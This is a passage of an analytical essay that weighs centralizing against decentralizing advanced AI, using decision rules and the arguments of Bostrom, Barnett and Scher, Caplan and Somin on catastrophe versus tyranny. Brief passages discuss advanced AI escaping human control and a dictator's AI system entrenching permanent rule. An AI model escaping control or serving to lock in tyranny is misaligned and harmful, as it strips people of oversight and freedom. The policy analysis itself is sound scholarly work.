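The most obvious objection to minimax regret is that it ignores probabilities. Suppose Daniel learned that there was a 90 per cent chance that destruction was easy and only a 1 per cent chance that the controller was abusive. His expected loss would be 0.9 catastrophes if AI were decentralized and 0.02 if it were centralized. His largest regrets would still be 1 and 2, however, so under the rule he should still decentralize. Defenders reply that minimax regret is for people who have no credible probabilities, and Daniel now has some. People without them can still use evidence to rule out rows of the table. If research proved that AI could not make mass destruction easy, the first two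 rows would disappear, and nobody would have a reason to centralize.

A more practical difficulty is the assumption that each policy fully prevents the disaster it is meant to prevent, which neither does in the base example. If, in some circumstances, only the decentralized policy leads to tyranny, or only the centralized one leads to catastrophe, the largest regret under both policies comes from the worse of the two disasters. Like maximin, minimax regret then does not rank one policy above the other.

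Herman Chernoff raised a different objection in 1954, which Manski recounts. Adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the other options has the smallest maximum regret. Ruth might, for example, also consider a radical policy of publishing every model and dismantling the security services. If destruction is hard and the controller abusive, this policy brings a gain of 0.75, on the scale where the catastrophe is a loss of 1. If destruction is easy, it leads to extinction, counted here as a loss of 2. Its largest regret is 2, so Ruth rejects it. But its possible gain raises the largest regret for centralizing from 0.5 to 1.25, while the largest regret for decentralizing stays at 1. Ruth therefore switches from centralizing to decentralizing, although she has learned nothing new about either option.

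Chernoff thought this a very serious defect. Manski replies that breaking a principle of consistent choice matters only if it makes people worse off, and that no other option does at least as well as a unique minimax regret choice in all circumstances. He also cites Amartya Sen's view that such principles can't be judged apart from the context of the decision. These replies show that the rule won't lead Ruth to an obviously inferior policy, but they don't settle how long her list of options should be, and anyone who can add to the list can influence her choice.

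Minimax regret also favours mixing options where possible. In Manski's example, a planner can give one treatment to some patients and another to the rest, which limits the damage if either proves inferior. Applied to the table, his formula gives centralizing a share of 1/(1 + w), or two thirds for Ruth and one third for Daniel. But patients can be treated separately, whereas under Ruth's split, one dangerous model in the decentralized third of the world could devastate the whole world. A mixed AI policy would reduce regret in this way only if the risks of each policy shrank in proportion to its share.

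### Stochastic dominance

Stochastic dominance does give a clear answer in the base example, and it needs neither a severity weight nor an average. One option stochastically dominates another if it offers at least as high a chance of reaching each level of outcome, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes stochastic dominance as a general theory of rational choice.

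| Chance of avoiding | Decentralized | Centralized |
|---|---|---|
| Both disasters | 90% | 90% |
| Catastrophe (the worse disaster for Ruth) | 92% | 97% |
| Tyranny (the worse disaster for Daniel) | 98% | 93% |

Ruth thinks catastrophe is worse than tyranny, so only the first two rows matter to her. Centralizing dominates because it gives her the same chance of avoiding both disasters and a better chance of avoiding catastrophe. Daniel thinks tyranny is worse, so the first and third rows matter to him, and decentralizing dominates. Since the total risk of disaster is 10 per cent under either policy, the better policy for each of them is the one that makes the disaster they consider less bad more likely.

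Ruth would still centralize and Daniel would still decentralize even if they both became much more afraid of risk. However cautious people are, they should prefer an option that offers at least as good a chance of everything they want.

Stochastic dominance often fails to give an answer. If the chance of tyranny under centralized control rises from 7 to 9 per cent, the chance of avoiding both disasters by centralizing falls to 88 per cent. For Ruth, neither policy then dominates, because centralizing gives a better chance of avoiding catastrophe but a worse chance of avoiding both disasters. For Daniel, decentralizing still dominates. Tarsney replies that people are also uncertain about much else that affects how good the world will be, and that with enough of this background uncertainty, stochastic dominance can reach most of the plausible verdicts of expected-value reasoning. If so, Ruth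 may get an answer, but it will again depend on her severity weight.

### General risk aversion

With the chance of tyranny at 9 per cent, risk aversion could in principle matter. In the expected-loss model, the break-even weight is 5/7, or about 0.714. To measure how far risk aversion moves that weight, we need a rule that gives extra importance to bad outcomes without ignoring the rest.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed an alternative to minimizing expected loss. In *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2012), she objects that expected utility theory does not let people care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as its worst possible outcome. A review of her book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the problem with a version of the Allais paradox. A person might prefer a safe, fairly good prize to a gamble with a small risk of getting nothing worthwhile.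 But when a bad result is likely either way, the same person might prefer a 10 per cent chance of an excellent prize to a slightly higher chance of the fairly good one. Both preferences seem reasonable, yet no assignment of values to the prizes makes both fit expected utility theory.

Buchak's rule starts from a different way of writing an expected value, which *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) sets out. Begin with the worst outcome, then add each possible improvement, multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. For Ruth, and for anyone else with a w below 1, this gives:

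Value = −1 + A·(1 − w) + B·w

Here A is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and B is the chance of avoiding both disasters. Buchak replaces A and B with decision weights. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) describes these weights as the output of a function that turns each probability into another number between 0 and 1. A simple cautious choice is to square the probability, so that a 50 per cent chance of an improvement counts for 25 per cent, while a certain improvement keeps its full value.

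A is 92 per cent if AI is decentralized and 97 per cent if it is centralized. B is 90 per cent if AI is decentralized and 88 per cent if it is centralized. Squaring all four numbers raises the break-even weight between the two policies only slightly, from 0.714 to about 0.726. A person with a weight of 0.72 would switch policies, but Ruth, at 0.5, would not.

The break-even weight moves little because squaring the probabilities widens both gaps between the policies by almost the same factor. The gap in the chance of avoiding catastrophe grows from 5 points to 9.45, or 1.89 times, and the gap in the chance of avoiding both disasters grows from 2 points to 3.56, or 1.78 times. Centralizing does better on one and worse on the other, so the two increases nearly cancel. If the disasters were less likely, the chances of avoiding them would be closer to 1, both gaps would roughly double, and the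 break-even weight would move even less.

Much stronger risk aversion, such as raising the chances to the tenth power, moves the break-even weight noticeably, to about 0.81. But someone that cautious would value a 50 per cent chance of an improvement at about a thousandth of the improvement itself.

Risk aversion matters more when one side of the choice is certain. In the original base example, with tyranny at 7 per cent, Ruth would centralize even if it meant giving up ordinary benefits of AI worth up to 2.5 hundredths of a catastrophe. If she squares her chances, that limit rises to about 4.7 hundredths, because squaring gives the disasters more weight but leaves a guaranteed loss unchanged. A cautious person who ranks catastrophe below tyranny may therefore accept much slower progress in medicine or science.

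Critics of Buchak's rule argue that people who follow it can be led to accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak, 2017) responds to criticism on this point and on her treatment of the Allais preferences. One possible defence is that a cautious person who knew about the whole set in advance would judge it as a single gamble and refuse. This defence is easier to accept for a single large decision about AI than for bets made every day.

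Risk aversion can reverse a choice between a gamble and a safe middle option. Richard Pettigrew argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that people who care mainly about the distant future should use a decision theory sensitive to risk, and that such a theory sometimes recommends hastening human extinction. Suppose survival offers a 60 per cent chance of a wonderful future worth 1 and a 40 per cent chance of a miserable one worth −1, while extinction is worth 0. Survival has an expected value of 0.2, but a risk-averse rule that squares the 60 per cent gives the wonderful future a weight of 0.36 and the miserable one 0.64, which lowers the value of survival to −0.28, below that of extinction. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that our actions affect which people will exist and what attitudes to risk they will have, which makes it hard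 to justify such caution on their behalf. It adds that even a very risk-averse person might do better to work directly on the dangers that would make the future miserable.

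## The case for putting catastrophe first

Ruth supports centralizing because she thinks the catastrophe is worse than tyranny. Someone who thinks tyranny is worse could still support centralizing if the catastrophe were likely enough. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives the most developed argument that it might be likely enough. The paper covers dangerous technology in general and discusses what kind of government could survive it.

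### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning the technology did good. Some have been grey, meaning it did moderate harm or had mixed results. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls through luck, since its technology policy has not been especially careful or wise.

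Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. The energy is cheap by comparison. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculates that electricity equal to a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about 50,000 dollars. Bostrom imagines a history in which the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and some glass. Students would soon work out the method, and a few people would start destroying cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

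The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes what they are doing.
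- No institution can reliably solve global coordination problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many want money, status or comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Proliferation is only one of the dangers the hypothesis covers. A new weapon might give powerful states a strong reason to strike first, or billions of people might each do a little harm by using a profitable technology. Stricter policing at home would not stop a state from striking first, and Bostrom thinks it could make conflict between states worse. The case for keeping AI away from most people rests on the danger that destruction becomes too easy, which Szilard's imaginary discovery illustrates.

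### Why a few people are enough

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual of people whom no punishment could deter. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. The number needed to devastate civilization depends on the weapon. If nuclear bombs were easy to make, hundreds of people would each have to destroy a city, though they would not need to coordinate. With a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, one group would be enough. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years even if the work took five semi-skilled people a year.

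Suppose, for illustration, that one holder in a million would start such a pandemic, and that each decides independently. The chance that at least one of n holders does so is 1 − 0.999999ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for 100,000 holders, 63 per cent for a million, and more than 99.9 per cent for ten million.

Bostrom suggests that halving the number of would-be attackers, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the new technology would be. Suppose there are 10,000 willing attackers, and the number needed to devastate civilization could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the group to 5,000 prevents devastation only if more than 5,000 are needed, which has a probability of about 7.5 per cent. Cutting the group to 1,000 raises the probability of preventing devastation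 to 25 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to access. If a fixed share of users is dangerous, a rule that halves the number of users also halves the number of attackers, but that may achieve little. People who accept this reasoning will therefore want to cut access to a small fraction of what it would otherwise be, and to do so early. Bostrom notes that when a dangerous technology first appears, it may require expertise and special equipment, so only workers in certain laboratories can use it. Screening those workers could meaningfully reduce the risk for a few years and give governments time to prepare before the technology becomes easy for everyone else to use.

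### Why milder measures may fail

Governments could try to keep the dangerous knowledge secret, but Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure". Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. Other scientists would also have rediscovered it. Restricting materials works well when a weapon needs something rare, such as plutonium, but not when it needs only glass and batteries. Deterrence fails against people who are willing to die, even if the police catch every one of them.

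Stopping technological development altogether would do so much harm that Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe itself. He favours slowing the most dangerous research and speeding up work on protection, but these measures cannot solve the problem on their own if attack remains much easier than defence.

AI may be easier to restrict than glass. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, describes advanced chips as a useful point of control because training a leading model takes many of them, large collections are easy to detect, and the supply chain is concentrated. Barnett and Scher warn that this may not last, because better algorithms could reduce the number of chips needed and more countries could learn to make their own.

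Bostrom rules out these measures as general solutions and turns to preventive policing and global governance. His most vivid example of preventive policing is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings, and officers step in when someone seems to be preparing an attack. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost 140 dollars per person per year, less than 1 per cent of global economic output. Global governance is also necessary, because a pandemic that began in the one country without such a system could kill people everywhere.

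Centralizing AI is a much narrower measure than universal surveillance, and might make such surveillance unnecessary if only the most capable models could help people cause mass destruction. But it would not be enough if someone used such a model to find an easy method and published it, because others could follow the method without AI.

### What Bostrom concludes

Bostrom concludes that there is a pro tanto reason (one that other reasons can outweigh) to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He does not say whether these powers would be desirable overall.

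The break-even weight shows this proportionality. Let v be the probability that AI makes mass destruction easy within the period that matters. If it does, let d be the chance of catastrophe under the decentralized option and c the chance under the centralized one. If there is no catastrophe otherwise, p_D is v·d and p_C is v·c, so

w* = v·(d − c) / (q_C − q_D)

Doubling v doubles w*. The base example fits this formula if v is 10 per cent, d is 80 per cent and c is 30 per cent. Only v changes in the table, and the tyranny risks stay at 2 and 7 per cent. All the numbers are illustrative.

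| Chance that AI makes mass destruction easy (v) | p_D | p_C | w* | Ruth (w = 0.5) | Daniel (w = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1.5% | 0.5 | Either | Decentralize |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 1 | Centralize | Decentralize |
| 20% | 16% | 6% | 2 | Centralize | Either |

Daniel would therefore centralize if he put v above 20 per cent, and Ruth would stop supporting centralization if she put v below 5 per cent.

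Bostrom's argument supports only certain powers. A state would need the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as releasing a pathogen, but not the power to control opinions or lifestyles. At the global level, there would need to be a way to settle disputes that could otherwise devastate civilization. Bostrom says that in theory one dominant superpower could do this by imposing its will on everyone else in an emergency. That arrangement might lower p_C as much as a fair treaty would, but its q_C would probably be much higher.

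### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom takes the danger of tyranny seriously. He warns that a world government captured by a harmful ideology or interest group might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way to live.

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for a specific threat before building these tools. A reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, but if a blogger explained how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon, governments might have only days or hours to act. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it creates a risk "even if one does not intend for the key to be turned." Safeguards could include requiring several independent parties to agree before the system operates, but he leaves open how well such safeguards would work.

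In the model, this policy raises q_C whether or not AI makes mass destruction easy, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe only if it does. When v is 10 per cent, there is a 90 per cent chance that society takes on the added risk of tyranny and gets no protection in return. A centralized AI project would be a similar gamble. Even if its founders never abused their position, they would have gathered models, chips and expert staff that a later government could seize.

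Bostrom then argues that building such a system might not increase the risk of tyranny at all. A well-intentioned project that begins in calm times could pre-empt a more dangerous one that frightened governments would otherwise start in a crisis. If the 2 per cent in the base example leaves out the risk from such a crisis project, q_D should be higher. Suppose the decentralized option carries a 10 per cent chance of an attack that makes governments seize control of AI in a hurry, and hurried control has a one in four chance of becoming permanent tyranny. Then q_D rises to 4.5 per cent, centralizing adds only 2.5 points of tyranny risk, and w* rises to 2, so Daniel has no preference between the policies. If the chance of such an attack is 20 per cent, q_D reaches 7 per cent, the same as q_C, and centralizing is better however bad a person thinks tyranny is.

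This argument depends on the early system replacing the hurried one. A terrible attack could still happen under centralized control, and a frightened government would then already have the tools to crack down. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that even a system that worked as intended might inspire others that lack the same democratic safeguards. Both possibilities raise q_C and weaken the case for acting early.

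Bostrom's last point is that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting to gain the ability to prevent mass destruction. In the base example, that is true only for someone with a w below 1. He gives no figure for w, so his remark cannot settle the choice. He also mentions other benefits of effective policing, such as less crime, which would lower b.

### A halt instead of a race

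People who put catastrophe first can oppose a single national AI project. Barnett and Scher compare four scenarios and reject the national project as too dangerous. In that scenario, "US National Project", the US government takes over domestic AI development and races to build systems far more capable than people, hoping to gain control over AI worldwide. Under "Light-Touch", private companies continue with little government interference, much as they did in May 2025, when Barnett and Scher published their agenda. Under "Threat of Sabotage", rival states slow AI development by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

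Their preferred scenario is an international "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, followed by a halt that might last for decades. They rate each scenario on four risks.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
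| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Misuse" includes catastrophes that malicious or careless people cause with AI, and "bad lock-in" includes a stable global dictatorship. Moving from Light-Touch to a US National Project reduces the first risk and increases the second, as centralizing does in the base example. It also makes war more likely and leaves the risk of losing control to AI high. Moving from Light-Touch to a halt reduces the risk of misuse without changing the rating for lock-in. If the two "mid" ratings meant the same probability, q_C would equal q_D and the severity weight would not matter. But 4 per cent and 9 per cent could both count as "mid", and with that difference Ruth and Daniel would still disagree.

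These ratings are the researchers' own judgements. They prefer a halt in large part because they believe advanced AI would probably escape human control, which they list among the assumptions readers may reject. A reader who rejects it could still prefer a halt to a national project because of the ratings for war and lock-in, but would have less reason to accept decades without the benefits of more capable AI, a loss the model includes in b.

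Barnett and Scher accept that someone could abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends, but they think careful design and enforcement by many countries would reduce this danger. They think a halt imposed by a victorious US project would be worse because one country would hold all the power. A halt would also reduce the danger because nobody would possess the most capable AI while it lasted. Enforcing it would still require governments to monitor computing power, and they warn that central control of that power carries "a major risk of authoritarian control". They leave the question of how to avoid this over a long moratorium to further research.

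Barnett and Scher also doubt that Light-Touch would do much to prevent abuse of power. Competition between AI companies might spread power more evenly, but it might also produce extreme economic inequality, and a would-be ruler could still use methods such as extortion. They consider the net effect unclear. Light-Touch also leaves society exposed to terrorists who do not fear retaliation, so its supporters need a working defence against every weapon that AI makes easier to build. Barnett and Scher expect biological weapons to remain easier to use than to stop.

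### Would a powerful government reduce the risk?

All of this assumes that a government able to prevent catastrophe would do so, which *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* disputes. Governments could already end farm and fossil-fuel subsidies that do widespread harm, but they keep paying them because well-organized groups benefit. A world government could spread the cost of such favours over billions more people, who would each have even less reason to object.

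The essay also argues that a government can prevent disasters for centuries only if it stays in power, so it would have reason to crush dissent and suppress any invention that might strengthen its opponents. Such a government would want the most dangerous technologies for itself, including nuclear weapons and the AI that runs its surveillance. States have also caused the disasters that came closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests, for example, may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population.

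If this is right, p_C is higher than supporters of central control suppose. If p_C exceeds p_D, centralizing would raise both risks and be the worse policy at any severity weight. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that stronger policing or global governance could increase civilization's total vulnerability. In another footnote, he considers rulers who might kill much of their own population once AI police could put down any revolt and robots could replace workers. He adds that such rulers would usually have less reason to kill, because they could stay in power without it and automation would create plenty of wealth to share.

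Critics replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the essay overstates what Bostrom recommends. He does write that it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means to monitor its citizens continuously, but he is discussing a hypothetical pathogen that could kill billions after a single malicious use. The essay's author admitted to some loose wording but rejected even this narrower claim, because vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems might also stop such a pathogen. A critic answered that if these defences worked, the pathogen would not be a black ball. This reading makes Bostrom's argument much easier to defend but less useful to a government. Before using it to justify surveillance, the government would need evidence that a real threat would defeat all the ordinary defences.

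The other main dispute was whether faster progress makes the world safer. The essay assumes that every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn. If people draw a black ball and its antidote separately and in random order, the black ball comes first half the time, but if they draw both at once, it never does. The essay concludes that many inventors working quickly and freely would be safer than a few working slowly under supervision.

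One critic objected that a defence must be deployed as well as discovered. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, but a vaccine may have to reach billions of people. Far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, though, and the critic was unsure which consideration would prove stronger. The author replied by defining an antidote as a defence cheap and powerful enough to work even if people discover it at the same time as the threat. That answers the objection, but it makes the original assumption much harder to believe. Even if a vaccine is possible for every pathogen, people may not be able to make and distribute it before the pathogen spreads.

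The same critic pointed out that the world might need unusually strong surveillance only during an especially dangerous period and only for certain activities, so permanent control over everything would not follow. If a government gave up its powers afterwards, q_C would be lower, though someone would have to make it give them up. The essay accepts that more modest international policing of specific technologies might help, and cites the limits on nuclear weapons as a success.

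### Could surveillance create more attackers?

Surveillance might also make people more willing to destroy civilization. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. The effect is named after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears that stricter policing will lead towards totalitarianism, which will create more would-be attackers, who will seem to justify even stricter policing.

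In the model, this would raise p_C. An increase from 3 to 4.5 per cent would lower w* from 1 to 0.7. The evidence for an effect of that size is thin, since Ćirković relies on a novel and on scholarship about totalitarian ideology, and does not measure how many people such regimes radicalize. Bostrom's reasoning suggests that the effect might be modest, because if halving the number of willing attackers makes little difference to the risk, doubling it should also make little difference. The effect would matter more under strict centralization, where only a few people have access and one embittered insider could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

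Ćirković also questions whether invention is a random draw. A good mechanic does not need to monitor every part of a car, because he knows how the parts fit together and which ones tend to fail. Researchers could similarly map how technologies depend on one another and look for black balls before anyone draws them. Governments could then restrict a few lines of research and leave the rest alone. Such a map would be very hard to make, and Ćirković acknowledges that some threats may be too complex to predict for a long time.

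### Making wide access safer

Nielsen does not dismiss the danger. He points out that Admiral William Leahy, a weapons expert, was sure the atomic bomb would never go off. People who lack the relevant science may find a real danger absurd, so the strangeness of the Vulnerable World Hypothesis is poor evidence against it.

Nielsen thinks the debate needs a rival hypothesis. His Friendly World Hypothesis is that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition continues. Many positions lie between the two hypotheses, and a person's position will strongly affect how they think the world should be governed. In the model, someone close to the Friendly World Hypothesis has a low v and therefore a low w*.

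The value of v also depends on what people do. Nielsen observes that a pathogen's ability to start a pandemic depends on how well existing immune systems can fight it, as well as on the laws of physics. Better defences could make the world less vulnerable without centralizing anything. If they lowered p_D in the base example from 8 to 5 per cent and left the other probabilities unchanged, w* would fall to 0.4, and Ruth would prefer wide access.

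Nielsen's main criticism is that Bostrom urges people to favour protective technologies without explaining how to give them an incentive to do so. Much of the benefit of safety goes to people who have not paid for it, so companies provide too little of it. Nielsen would like to change markets and other liberal institutions so that they reward safer technology, perhaps with a tax on dangerous AI similar to a carbon tax. He admits he struggles with how to do this. One difficulty is that such a tax would have to cover future harms as well as present ones.

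## The case for putting tyranny first

Fear of a catastrophe could lead people to create a government that later oppresses them. The economist Bryan Caplan warned of this in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's book on global catastrophic risks. He argues mostly from why past tyrannies ended and what could make a future one last.

### Why past totalitarian regimes ended

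A totalitarian regime forces its entire population to serve the state. The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were murderous but fairly short-lived. Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. In chapter excerpts published on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be brief or the world was lucky. If they were, totalitarianism probably isn't a global catastrophic risk, but if the world was lucky, future rulers could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

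Caplan thinks whether a tyranny lasts depends on who takes over when a leader dies. The regime survives only if the next generation of leaders still believes in it, and the surest way to keep them believing is to cut them off from the outside world. But a country that does this falls behind its freer rivals. If it lets its future leaders study those rivals instead, they find out how much better people live there, and some lose faith.

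A world government would end this dilemma. It would have no rivals to keep up with, no freer country for its officials to envy, and no foreign army that could defeat it. Technology could then make succession safer for the regime. In a passage reprinted by Econlib, Caplan imagines a ruling party that uses genetic tests to exclude people predisposed to critical thinking, or a state that breeds loyal citizens and raises them in its own orphanages. Before long, a secret sceptic would have almost no chance of reaching the top.

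AI might remove a dictator's need for a successor. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes a dictator who puts an AI system in charge of the army, surveillance and computer security, with orders to pursue the same goals after the dictator's death. Multiple copies and error-correcting software could keep those goals from drifting. Earlier rulers had much less to work with. Nursultan Nazarbayev, the former leader of Kazakhstan, spent millions in state funds on efforts to extend life, which reportedly produced a yogurt drink. But the dictator would need an AI system that keeps following its instructions for centuries, and someone who expects advanced AI to escape human control should doubt that a dictator could manage this.

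A reader of the 2005 excerpts objected that a world government would also deprive a despot of his best excuse, the foreign enemies that Hitler and many others used to justify their powers. But fear of catastrophe could serve the same purpose. According to an earlier version of the profile by 80,000 Hours, Caplan sees fascism and communism as movements that believed the world faced a grave danger that only great sacrifices could avert. A government whose purpose was to prevent engineered pandemics could always cite such a danger.

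### Caplan's estimates

Caplan gave a 5 per cent probability that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admitted that this involved guesswork. The estimate leaves out tyrannies that control only part of the world and includes regimes that fall after a thousand years, which are not strictly permanent.

In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Caplan also put the probability at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease over the thousand years, and at 25 per cent if it falls to one. If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, he estimated 3 per cent with reproductive freedom preserved and 10 per cent with extensive government regulation of the technology.

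Each pair can serve as q_D and q_C, with the dispersed arrangement representing the decentralized option. The table shows w·(q_C − q_D), the number of percentage points by which centralizing would have to reduce catastrophe risk to break even.

| What is centralized | q_D | q_C | Points to remove if w = 0.5 (Ruth) | If w = 1 | If w = 2 (Daniel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government of the world | 0.1% | 25% | 12.45 | 24.9 | 49.8 |
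| Control of genetic screening | 3% | 10% | 3.5 | 7 | 14 |

At a severity weight of 1, a world government would have to remove 24.9 points of catastrophe risk to be worth accepting. The base example contains only 8 points, so even Ruth would reject a world government that removed them all. The genetic screening case is closer to the choice about AI because it concerns who controls a technology. In that case, Ruth would accept centralizing if it removed 5 points, as in the base example, but Daniel would not.

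The comparison is fair only if both risks cover the same period, and the risk of catastrophe accumulates over a thousand years. If, for illustration, the chance of a proliferation catastrophe is 0.05 per cent a year with decentralized AI and 0.01 per cent a year under a world government, the risk over a thousand years would be about 39 per cent and 10 per cent respectively. The world government would then reduce the risk by roughly 30 percentage points, enough to justify it at a weight of 1, even on Caplan's figures.

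The 25 per cent figure also covers every way the number of countries could fall to one, including conquest by an already totalitarian state. A union formed by democracies through a treaty might be much less dangerous. The 24.9-point gap therefore probably overstates how much risk people would add by choosing to unite.

Centralizing AI need not produce a world government either, since a single American project would leave all other countries in place, at least at first. Suppose centralizing raised the chance of a world government by 20 percentage points, and Caplan's two figures for the risk of tyranny, with and without a world government, applied. Centralizing would then add about 5 points of tyranny risk, the same increase as in the base example. The more likely an AI project is to grow into a world government, the larger that increase would be.

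### Is uniting more dangerous than the threat?

In a passage he later quoted on Econlib, Caplan asks those who want countries to unite against threats to humanity to consider that "unification itself is the greater threat". He fears that people will use "overblown doomsday worries" to justify a world government that then becomes totalitarian.

He bases this on the drastic solutions tried in the twentieth century. He argues that few problems turned out to be as intolerable as people thought at the time. Countries that did nothing about poverty often grew rich gradually, while those that took drastic measures to end it often stopped growing and sometimes suffered famine.

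Caplan's case for putting tyranny first is mainly a claim that catastrophe is unlikely. He wrote that nuclear war was the only danger in the book, which also covered AI and nanotechnology, that gave him pause. If a world government removed one point of catastrophe risk and added 24.9 points of tyranny risk, w* would be 0.04, so a person could think tyranny a twentieth as bad as catastrophe and still oppose the world government. Caplan's conclusion therefore doesn't require an unusual horror of tyranny, and he said he had never lost a night's sleep over his own scenario.

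This position requires confidence that the alarm is exaggerated, and the example of poverty is a poor test of that. A country that neglects poverty can change course later, but it may not get the chance if it neglects a pathogen able to kill billions. Caplan also formed his view of AI long before models could find flaws in software or give useful laboratory advice. The history he cites is a good reason to examine frightening claims closely, but it cannot show that a particular claim is false.

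### Nowhere else to go

In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the legal scholar Ilya Somin adds that nobody could emigrate from a world government. Today people can often leave a bad government, and Somin thinks this "foot voting" works better in important ways than voting at the ballot box. Voters have little reason to learn about policy because one vote almost never changes an election, but a family that moves abroad does change the government it lives under, so it has a strong reason to choose carefully.

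The possibility that people will leave also restrains governments before anyone does. Countries compete for workers and investment, and they can copy each other's successes. Somin, who favours free trade and a strong presumption of open borders, opposes world government partly because it would end this competition. He concedes that a world government might make it easier to move between regions, but notes that many governments restrict movement within their own borders.

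The loss of exit affects two terms in the model. Worse policies and less innovation are ordinary harms that count toward b, and they arise even if the government stays democratic. If the government turns abusive, its victims have no refuge and no foreign allies, so the abuse is more likely to become permanent and q_C rises. Similarly, on a smaller scale, if one project controlled the most capable AI, a hospital or laboratory that lost access could not switch to a competitor.

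Somin also argues that small risks accumulate. He imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship in any given year, and says the risk over a century is 37 per cent. The risk is actually about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), which strengthens his point; 37 per cent is roughly the chance that democracy survives. For the risk over a century to be only 7 per cent, the figure for tyranny in the base example, the annual chance would have to be about 1 in 1,400.

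The calculation assumes that the annual chance never changes. If it falls after the first few generations of leaders, as Armstrong suspected, most of the risk comes early and the total levels off. Somin replies that the early years would be unusually bad. Most of the world's people have little or no experience of living in a stable democracy, and he thinks average political development is closer to Germany in 1933 than to today's United States. He guesses that the probability of full totalitarianism, the worst case, is "far less than 50 percent" within a century or two of a world government's creation.

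He disputes the benefits too. A world government with the only nuclear weapons would not fear retaliation, so it could destroy a rebellious city as a warning to others, which would raise p_C. He also thinks a few major powers can solve most global problems by agreement, as countries did with the 1987 Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. Each large power knows that the deal will collapse if it cheats, and a small country that refuses to take part does little damage.

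Some cheating was tolerable in protecting the ozone layer, but it would not be if one release of a pathogen could kill billions. An agreement among major powers would therefore work for AI only as long as nobody else can build or steal a dangerous model. That might be the case while training one takes huge numbers of advanced chips, but once others can build or steal one, Somin's alternative loses much of its appeal.

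### Power that wrongs people even if nobody abuses it

Some people object to centralizing regardless of how the project's leaders are likely to behave, because a project that gained the power to take over the world would leave every other country, company and person dependent on its goodwill. A slave with a kind master is still a slave, and people who live safely and comfortably at someone else's discretion have also lost something. Similarly, the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination holds that people are free only if nobody can interfere with them at will, even if nobody does.

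On this view, it matters how a project gains its power. It is legitimate to persuade others to share your values or to grow rich by selling them things they want, but not to acquire the means to overrule everyone unless they have consented. One could argue that doing so violates their rights, breaks the terms on which people cooperate, or is something a decent person would not do. A coalition of many countries would be less objectionable than one company, but it would still need its citizens' consent, which would be hard to get if AI advanced too fast for public debate.

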